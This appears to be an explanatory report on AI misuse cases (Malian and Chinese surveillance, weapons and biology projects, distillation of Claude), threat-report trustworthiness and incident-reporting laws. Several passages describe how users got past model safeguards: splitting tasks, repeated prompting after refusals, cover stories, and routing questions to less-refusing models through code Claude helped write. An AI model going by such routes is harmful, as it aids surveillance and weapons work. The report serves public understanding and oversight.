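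## Surveillance, weapons, biology and model copying in the published reports

Outsiders can often find the work of propagandists and scammers, who have to reach people, but someone who builds a surveillance system or a missile works mostly in private, and an AI developer may be the first outsider to see the project. Most of the public cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, in which the company also accuses several Chinese companies of copying Claude.

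### One consultant in Mali

Anthropic describes a surveillance system called Lakana 360 that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, built it for the state intelligence service, using Claude for most of the engineering. The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by their voices when they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, and look people up in the national biometric register.

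Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the system to get around that requirement. An intelligence officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model, without a warrant check, because the consultant had it removed from this part of the system. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, so a dossier could have serious consequences for the person it describes.

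Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not affect the system already in use. Claude had helped write the software, which ran on local computers, where a different model wrote the dossiers. The consultant lost Claude's help with repairs and new features, but could look for another model to provide it.

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it links to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user was building a platform to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning. The project was still a pilot at the time of the ban, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the project's later stages against real targets.

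### Iranian and Chinese security agencies

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. Both units supplied data to a central system in which each person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for "action".

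Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of the tools. Another Iranian user built spying software and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less effective when the user split the job into small pieces, as the hackers behind GTG-1002 had done.

Some Chinese users had Claude do the surveillance work itself. A police academy student asked it for a report on people who might cause unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A ban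 disrupts this kind of work more than it disrupted the system in Mali, because the bureau needed a model every day. But the bureau had also written a staff manual, much of which would probably work with another model.

In another Chinese case, a user who spoke no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. It doesn't say whether anyone agreed to inform.

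Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper but doesn't change whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The cases fit this, since nearly all the targets belonged to groups that these governments already watched. Cheaper surveillance could still affect many more people, because an agency that once had time to follow only a movement's leaders could start following its ordinary members.

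OpenAI had found a similar project by February 2025. It banned a group of users, probably in China, who wrote sales pitches for a tool that would watch social media for calls to protest against China's human rights record. The users claimed that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. One user had ChatGPT fix the tool's code, but the tool appeared to run on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, so banning the ChatGPT accounts probably wouldn't have stopped it. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the tool, and the sales pitches are weak evidence that it worked.

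### Six weapons cases

Anthropic published six cases about conventional weapons. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that controls them. The other two concern buying parts and gathering intelligence.

| Who | Purpose | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | A guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly over 2,000 km, and a further set of missiles, including a hypersonic one | A test launch of the rocket, which apparently failed |
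| Freelancers in Russia | A swarm of exploding drones able to choose targets, including people, without human approval | Simulations, and code running on real circuit boards |
| A defence researcher in China | Software for choosing which radars and air defences to jam or suppress first | Twelve versions, tested in simulation |
| Someone probably linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | A system for intercepting torpedoes | A specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
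| A procurement manager in Moscow | Buying goods with military and civilian uses despite European export controls | Price requests and tender documents; the buyer described one order as shipped |
| A defence writer in China | Intelligence on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |

The Yemeni group went furthest. Within hours of its failed test launch, members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a working weapon, and a failed flight falls short of level 6 on the technology readiness scale. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through, partly because members hid what the software was for. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a set of simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude.

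The Russian drone team used nine accounts, eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs, so an investigator who looked at one of those eight would have found nothing wrong. The team claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry. Anthropic couldn't verify this and doesn't think the team was a state body.

Midway through the Chinese project on air defences, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. This makes an innocent explanation for the software harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that anyone planned an attack, since armed forces simulate many wars they never fight.

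Procurement is harder to detect than weapons design because a request for a price quote looks the same whoever sends it. The Moscow buyer explained in briefings to a superior that the purchases were meant to get around European export controls. Without those briefings, Anthropic might have seen only ordinary office work.

### What a developer sees that an inspector doesn't

Governments, United Nations panels and independent investigators have usually uncovered weapons programmes like these from recovered hardware and public sources. They may have to wait for wreckage from a missile launch. Anthropic could see some of the work while it was under way. The Yemeni group reported its own failed launch, which an outside investigator might never have heard about.

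Developers see only what people tell the model. Anthropic says its view of the wider Yemeni programme was limited, and it couldn't examine the rocket. An inspector with the hardware can check a serial number and trace a part to its manufacturer. Developers and inspectors could help each other. Anthropic says it shared information with public and private partners, but it doesn't name them.

The cases also don't show how common this work is worldwide. All six come from China, Russia and Yemen. Anthropic's policy allows separate contract terms for some governments, so similar work for an approved customer might not count as misuse.

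### Five biology cases

Anthropic chose its five biology cases because the work could support a weapons programme. It doesn't claim that any of the researchers was making a weapon or meant to harm anyone.

| Research | Reason for concern | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease | Plans to enhance the virus at a military research institute | A classifier blocked the grant application; Claude later edited research documents |
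| Bird flu | Plans to study changes that could help the virus spread among mammals | Mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Study of how the viruses disable immune defences | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A search for painkillers and other drugs that also covered paralysing toxins | Help with a catalogue and a design tool |
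| Various toxins | Deliberately vague progress reports for a national programme | Help with the research and the reports |

The chikungunya and bird flu projects involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early or develop a vaccine. It can also produce a more dangerous virus, which could escape by accident even if nobody intends to make a weapon.

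Anthropic couldn't tell suspicious research from legitimate research by content alone, so it also considered who was doing the work and how they behaved. In the chikungunya case, the application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that hid its users' locations and later sent biology questions to other companies' models, which were less likely to refuse. According to The Next Web, Klein told The New York Times that Anthropic didn't know whether the research was meant to produce a weapon but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

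Military ties, a hidden location and vague progress reports don't prove that a biology researcher is working on a weapon. Armies study mosquito-borne diseases because soldiers catch them. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, whether they are working on a vaccine or a weapon. And a researcher might keep a progress report vague to protect an unpublished discovery.

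Anthropic looked at 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Working for such an institution is therefore a poor reason to suspect a particular biologist, though it is a better reason to examine a project that already seems dangerous.

Anthropic could ban the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to decide whether they had bad intentions. A scientist doing the same research in a supported country would be a harder case. To address such cases, Anthropic offers its strongest biology capabilities only to verified users.

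The existing safeguards had mixed results. They confined the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which limited the help available. They did little to hinder the venom and toxin work, because Anthropic designed them to keep beginners away from known biological weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. The people behind the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the ban. Claude then wrote much of the code that redirected biology questions to other models, because the developer described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

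Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and research techniques involved. It says it also withheld the specific biological agents, although it names chikungunya. It wanted to protect the scientists, who could be harmed if identified, and publishing the techniques might also have helped someone repeat the work. But without these details, a virologist can't judge whether the experiments were unusual for the field.

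Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. The eight case studies in OpenAI's February 2025 report cover surveillance, hacking, scams and influence operations, but not biology or weapons development.

### Copying Claude

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls the technique legitimate but objects when a competitor uses it secretly and without permission. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

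The numbers in Anthropic's September report are much larger.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

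Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes before it answers, and used it to train three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic had already complained to US senators in June that Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). At the time, Anthropic considered this the largest known attack of its kind on the company (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

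The June and September figures are hard to reconcile. If both are complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million exchanges after the period the letter covered. At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million a day, that would have taken about six weeks. The campaign may have grown that quickly, but it seems more likely that Anthropic linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter.

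According to Anthropic, Moonshot collected training data and also secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi model. It did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, uploaded camera records about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek passed on customers' requests in much the same way, and one of its customers exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

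### OpenAI's 15,000 accounts

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, starting in the first week of July, to extract its models' reasoning, which is hidden from users. The people responsible manipulated the models into revealing it, without breaking into OpenAI's systems or getting direct access to stored conversations.

Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of four prompts per user, so few of these users would have stood out by volume. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, by contrast, fraudulent accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day each. Because use per account differs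 so much between campaigns, the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much anyone copied.

OpenAI has since made its models' reasoning harder to extract. In its internal tests, the average success rate of extraction attempts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Attackers may find methods that those tests don't include.

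### The evidence and the replies

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure all of it was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. In February, Anthropic had explained its attributions a little more. It linked one campaign to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior employees, and another to MiniMax partly because the timing fitted that company's product plans. Its September report gives no comparable explanation for Alibaba.

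OpenAI also told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions. Just Security treats this as corroboration of Anthropic's February account. Evidence from a second company is useful, though both companies compete with the firms they accuse.

The US government supports the accusations. In July, a White House official said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic's September case study on Moonshot doesn't mention Fable and says most of the redirected requests went to Opus. The NSA, CISA and FBI then accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that distillation was at the core of these companies'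 AI development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may still have copied the other models on the list, or copied these two later, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

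The accused companies have said little. Alibaba hadn't responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, by the time the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Moonshot didn't respond to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). The Next Web reports that Beijing rejected the US advisory's claims.

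Others have defended the Chinese companies. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that distillation was common across the industry. Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai objects that US companies are treating a widely accepted technique as theft and a threat to national security. These replies dispute whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happened. They don't address the fake accounts, which would break Anthropic's rules even if distillation were acceptable.

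### Does copying a model belong beside harm to people?

Anthropic's report covers both the copying of Claude and the design of Lakana 360, a Malian surveillance system, and the number of exchanges doesn't show which is worse. Alibaba's copying campaign involved 151 million exchanges, and its most obvious victim is Anthropic, which loses part of its lead over a competitor. Lakana 360 was designed by a single subscriber, and its victims are people whose calls a government can record.

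According to The News International, OpenAI argues that distillation creates "safety and national security risks" because others can copy a model without its safeguards. Anthropic makes the same argument and says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic's report gives no figures from that research and describes no case in which someone used a distilled model to hurt people.

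One of its cases does suggest that some competitors want dangerous capabilities. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker. But a company might want those skills so it can sell a tool for defenders, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

The campaigns also harmed people more directly. Anthropic says that the networks behind them used stolen credit cards and access keys, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on customers' private data, probably without telling those customers. These harms would belong in a threat report even if nobody had trained a model on the results.

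If Alibaba had used its real name, its own credit card and questions written by its own staff, there would have been no fraud and no exposed customers. There would still be a commercial dispute and a plausible safety risk that the public evidence doesn't yet measure. Alibaba might also use what it learned to offer the public a cheaper model, which would be bad for Anthropic but good for many other people. Authors have sued both Anthropic and OpenAI for training models on their books without permission, so neither company is a neutral judge of when copying is acceptable.

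The distinction also affects ordinary customers. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied material is less useful. If a developer wrongly suspected a hospital that sends thousands of similar requests a day, the hospital could get worse answers without knowing it. That risk might be reasonable if the aim is to prevent a biological attack, but it's much harder to justify if the main purpose is to protect a company's lead.

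## How threat reports are made and how far they can be trusted

Most public cases of AI misuse, including Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, rest largely on evidence that the company reporting them hasn't published. The company that finds an operation also holds the conversations, interprets them and chooses what to publish. Outsiders have confirmed parts of a few cases. Some laws now require developers to report incidents to governments, but the American laws cover almost none of the misuse described in the threat reports.

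### From a lead to a published case

Investigators start from what the company's tools, enforcement staff and partners find, so they miss operations that look like ordinary use and attackers who run a model on their own computers. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2025) called such reports a "brief window" and expected attackers to be running models locally within a year. More than a year later, many attackers still use Claude and ChatGPT, but the reports can't show how many have switched to local models.

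Once investigators have a lead, they read the account's conversations and search for matching traces elsewhere. They can see a hacker's plans and code but often not the victim's computers, so they may never learn whether an attack worked. They then try to work out who is responsible, which isn't always possible.

Investigators usually can't see what an operation does after they ban its accounts. Waiting to ban an account lets them learn more about the operation, but it also gives the user time to do more harm. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, it had no direct way to see what the group did next.

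Anthropic shares findings with governments, security partners and the public "when relevant". Partners may get server addresses and file fingerprints that the public never sees. A company may also keep a case private to protect a victim or a police investigation, or because the case is embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

The last step is choosing what to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report has a few dozen case studies from December 2025 to August 2026, a period in which the company banned more than 11 million accounts. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which is reasonable for a report meant to warn people, but this selection makes trends hard to judge. Suppose a team finds 100 equally dangerous operations every year and publishes the ten most unusual. Last year's ten no longer seem unusual, so this year's report features different ones, and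 readers conclude that attackers keep changing their methods. Ordinary phishing could double without appearing in the report.

### What each company publishes

The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed threat reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It found none about Meta's frontier models and listed none for xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu. The table adds later reports and two companies the institute didn't cover, Microsoft and Mistral.

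| Developer | Frequency | Case detail | Technical traces | Numbers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three reports in 2025, a long one in September 2026 | Long case studies | None for GTG-1002; a section on indicators for a Russian group in 2026 | Bans and appeals every six months | Outlines its steps; explains its ARiES score |
| OpenAI | Every few months | Long case studies | Fake websites and personas; overlaps with known hacking groups | Networks disrupted; no worldwide ban total | Rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale |
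| Google | Two reports in 2025, at least three in 2026 | Misuse of Gemini and other firms' tools | Names malware | No regular count of banned Gemini accounts found | Draws on its own break-in investigations |
| Microsoft | Occasional | Close analysis of malware | Server addresses, file names | No regular count of banned AI customers found | Watches attackers' infrastructure |
| Meta | Quarterly, on its social platforms | None on its AI models | None on its AI models | None on its AI models | None on its AI models |
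| xAI | None listed | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | None found | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek and Zhipu | None listed | – | – | – | – |

This silence is partly because Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers can't see what people do with downloaded copies of their models. That doesn't explain xAI's silence, since it runs Grok on its own service. A company that publishes no cases may still ban attackers, and it avoids headlines that connect its product with crime. Judging companies by the number of cases they publish would penalise those that report misuse.

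Companies also count different things. Suppose 40 people in a scam centre use 60 ChatGPT accounts to run three kinds of scam. A company could count this as one network, three cases or 60 banned accounts. A rising count from a single company is easier to interpret, but it could still mean better detection rather than more misuse.

OpenAI changed the format of its threat reports during 2026. In February it published a collection of cases, as it had in earlier years. In June it released a report on two groups of accounts whose common theme was American technology policy. It then published posts on single operations: a Cambodian scam network in July, the fake Burke Institute in August and a distillation campaign in September. Its October post covered two operations. OpenAI has also given older cases their own pages, including a phishing case from its October 2025 report.

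A post on one operation can come out sooner and is easier for outsiders to check. Two days after the Burke Institute post, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. But single posts don't cover a fixed period, so if OpenAI publishes nothing about hacking for six months, readers can't tell whether it found nothing, is still investigating or kept its findings private.

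### The argument over GTG-1002

Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 drew more criticism than any of its other reports. According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some people called it "made up".

The most practical complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that it offered no "actionable intelligence" and that the techniques were off-the-shelf and already detectable. According to The Stack, a security specialist known as djnn said such reports normally contain domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and the e-mail addresses they used for phishing.

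Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with information-sharing agreements. This partly answers Beaumont, since security firms can build the indicators into products that protect their customers. But it doesn't help organisations outside those groups or let independent researchers check the company's account.

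Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that critics also doubted the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. Easterly wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

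Klein conceded that the hardest part was building the software that coordinated the copies of Claude, and that people had to do this themselves. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That figure is only an estimate, but it is a better guide to what the attackers saved than the share of tasks Claude performed.

Press coverage made the attack sound worse than Anthropic had. CyberScoop reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said the group targeted about 30 and breached a handful. Without a list of victims, readers could not easily catch the mistake.

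Others saw the report as advertising or lobbying. One consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so LeCun also had an interest in the debate.

Anthropic benefits if people believe that Claude is powerful and that Anthropic's investigators are vigilant. But the report also included the unflattering details that the operators fooled Claude with a cover story and that Claude invented passwords. Anthropic said it had notified victims and the authorities, who could have exposed an invented attack, so fabrication is unlikely, though exaggeration is harder to rule out.

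OpenAI has a similar incentive. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them. Even if correct, this ratio is a poor measure of harm, because one scammer can use a single conversation to write a message that goes to thousands of victims.

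Attribution to the Chinese state was another weak point. Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. These working hours are weak evidence, since several countries share China's time zone and hackers can fake a schedule. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger, but Klein said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

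Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely watched American model, when they could build their own. Saade suggested that they might have wanted to be caught, to send Washington a message. A simpler explanation is that Claude may have been the best tool available. Anthropic has since described other users linked to the Chinese state, including a local security bureau that used Claude for routine briefings.

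Anthropic's later publications addressed some of these complaints. Its study of 832 banned accounts mapped attackers' methods, including GTG-1002's, to MITRE's standard catalogue. Its September 2026 report has a section on indicators for the Russian group GTG-20006 and names seven pieces of malware and an operator's online alias. The report also notes that free software such as PentAGI now provides much of the coordination that GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves. But none of this lets outsiders check the original claims about how autonomous GTG-1002 was.

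There is good reason to withhold some of what critics asked for, because a prompt that got past Claude's safeguards could also work for other attackers. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold server addresses, which are much less useful to other criminals, though publishing them warns the original group to move.

### Cases that outsiders confirmed

Microsoft (2026) provides the best outside support for one of Anthropic's cases, GTG-20006. It had been watching the kind of hotel Wi-Fi attack in that case since early May and published its own account on 31 July.

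Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts agree on several specific points. Both link the attackers to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard and describe malware that stops a computer's security software from receiving updates. Microsoft found a malicious program posing as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic lists one called CloudSyncSvc, which is probably the same program or a closely related one.

Each company also had information that the other lacked. Microsoft hadn't established how the attackers got into the Wi-Fi networks, but it suspected that the networks shared a supplier or system. Anthropic reported that the attackers had used stolen administrator credentials at the companies that run the networks. But Microsoft could examine the malware and saw the campaign spread across several countries.

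Microsoft wrote that AI supported "a significant portion" of the group's operations. One program contained detailed comments explaining each of its author's choices, which suggested that a model had helped write it. This is good evidence that the attackers used AI, but it can't show how much of the work Claude did. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its findings weren't fully independent.

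Even with this much evidence, attribution can be difficult. CPO Magazine reports that the security firm ReliaQuest had linked a similar hotel campaign to a different group, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft acknowledged that the two groups use similar methods but believes they operate separately.

Outside evidence also supported OpenAI's October 2025 report. That month, the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a hacking group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. Volexity had noticed that the group made nonsensical decisions, worked fast and ran an unusual variety of campaigns. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with the same group's. Volexity saw the attacks and OpenAI saw some of the preparation, so their agreement is more convincing than either company's findings alone. Hacking cases are the easiest to confirm because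 victims and security firms keep their own evidence.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

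The law defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds concern stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its own developer. Misuse by a customer can count under the fourth, which is harm from a catastrophic risk. For that, the model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also have done one of these:

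- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

GTG-1002 almost certainly wouldn't qualify as a critical safety incident, because people approved the main steps and nothing suggests a billion dollars in damage. The Yemeni missile project involved conventional weapons, and its test launch failed. If someone used a chatbot to plan a shooting that killed 60 people, that probably wouldn't qualify either, because a person would have carried out the attack. The 24-hour rule doesn't cover these cases, since it applies only to critical safety incidents.

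The duty to report incidents also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March aligned it with California's law. The New York State Senate's bill text uses the same definitions as California's law, so it also excludes nearly all misuse by customers. Large developers that fail to report could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

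An earlier version of the bill, which New York lawmakers passed in June 2025, would have covered more. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as an incident if the use showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, Anthropic might have had to report GTG-1002.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's reporting form follows the code's section on incidents, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template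 for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes.

The European definition is broader than the American ones. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death or serious damage to property. If criminals used Claude to shut down a hospital and a patient died, Anthropic might have to report it. A developer could object that its system had worked normally and the criminals were at fault. The Commission's draft guidance doesn't settle this because, according to Freshfields, it covers only a separate duty for high-risk systems.

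| Rule | Deadline | Misuse by customers | Who gets the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only in a catastrophe | State officials |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only in a catastrophe | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Possibly, if it leads to serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
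| China's generative AI rules | "Promptly" | Yes | The competent authorities |

AI providers in China have the clearest duty to report customers. The Future of Life Institute notes that they must stop any illegal content or misuse they detect and inform the authorities. China also outlaws a good deal of political speech, so a provider might have to report a dissident as well as a hacker.

The public will see little of what developers report under the California and New York laws, because both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's emergency office will send lawmakers and the governor an anonymised summary every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The reports California's lawmakers receive may also have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

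### Sharing between companies

Developers can warn each other without telling the public. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The forum's executive director told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

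The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members have shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things. It also announces a trial of sharing with AI companies outside the forum. But it doesn't say how often members share or whether a warning has ever stopped an attack.

The agreement focuses on public safety and national security. In it, "threats" means attempts to break into or manipulate a model, so a romance scam that uses ChatGPT normally would seem to fall outside the agreement. Companies share leads about such misuse anyway. WhatsApp's tip about the Cambodian scam network and OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about fake Kenyan tweets both led to bans.

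Badly written laws could discourage this kind of sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, warned against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report it. A company that isn't sure what it has found might then wait before warning a competitor. The forum's members would prefer fewer legal duties anyway, but the concern is reasonable because an early warning is most useful before anyone has all the facts.

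### A common format and independent checks

Threat reports still have no shared format, but governments have made some progress towards one for incident reports to authorities. The European Commission wants its incident reporting to align with a framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. California and New York can both accept reports that meet an equivalent federal standard.

A useful report format could be fairly simple. Each company would define what it counts as an operation, give the dates of its first lead and its ban, and state how confident it is about who was responsible. It would also say how many operations it had found but not published, so readers could see how selective the report is without learning details of those cases.

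A common format wouldn't show whether the claims in threat reports were true. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement of California's SB 53 will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the attorney general. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and most threat reports concern smaller harms.

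An independent auditor could read the original conversations under a confidentiality agreement. For GTG-1002, the auditor could count how often people intervened and how often Claude failed, which would answer much of Easterly's criticism without publishing any prompts. The auditor should also examine a random sample of unpublished cases, since checking only published cases wouldn't reveal what the company left out.

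## When developers report users to the police

California's and New York's incident laws cover almost no crimes by individual users, so a developer that finds someone describing a murder usually decides for itself whether to call the police. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which US law requires online services to report.

### Child abuse reports

These reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs. The center reviews each report and passes it to the police. The law requires companies to report material they know about but doesn't require them to search for it, so the number of reports depends partly on how hard a company looks.

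OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the first half of 2026.

These numbers can rise even if abuse doesn't. In its child safety report for early 2025, OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or file. If a man uploaded one illegal photograph in three conversations, OpenAI might report it three times, then send a supplement if it found signs that he was abusing a child himself. That would count as four reports about one man and one photograph.

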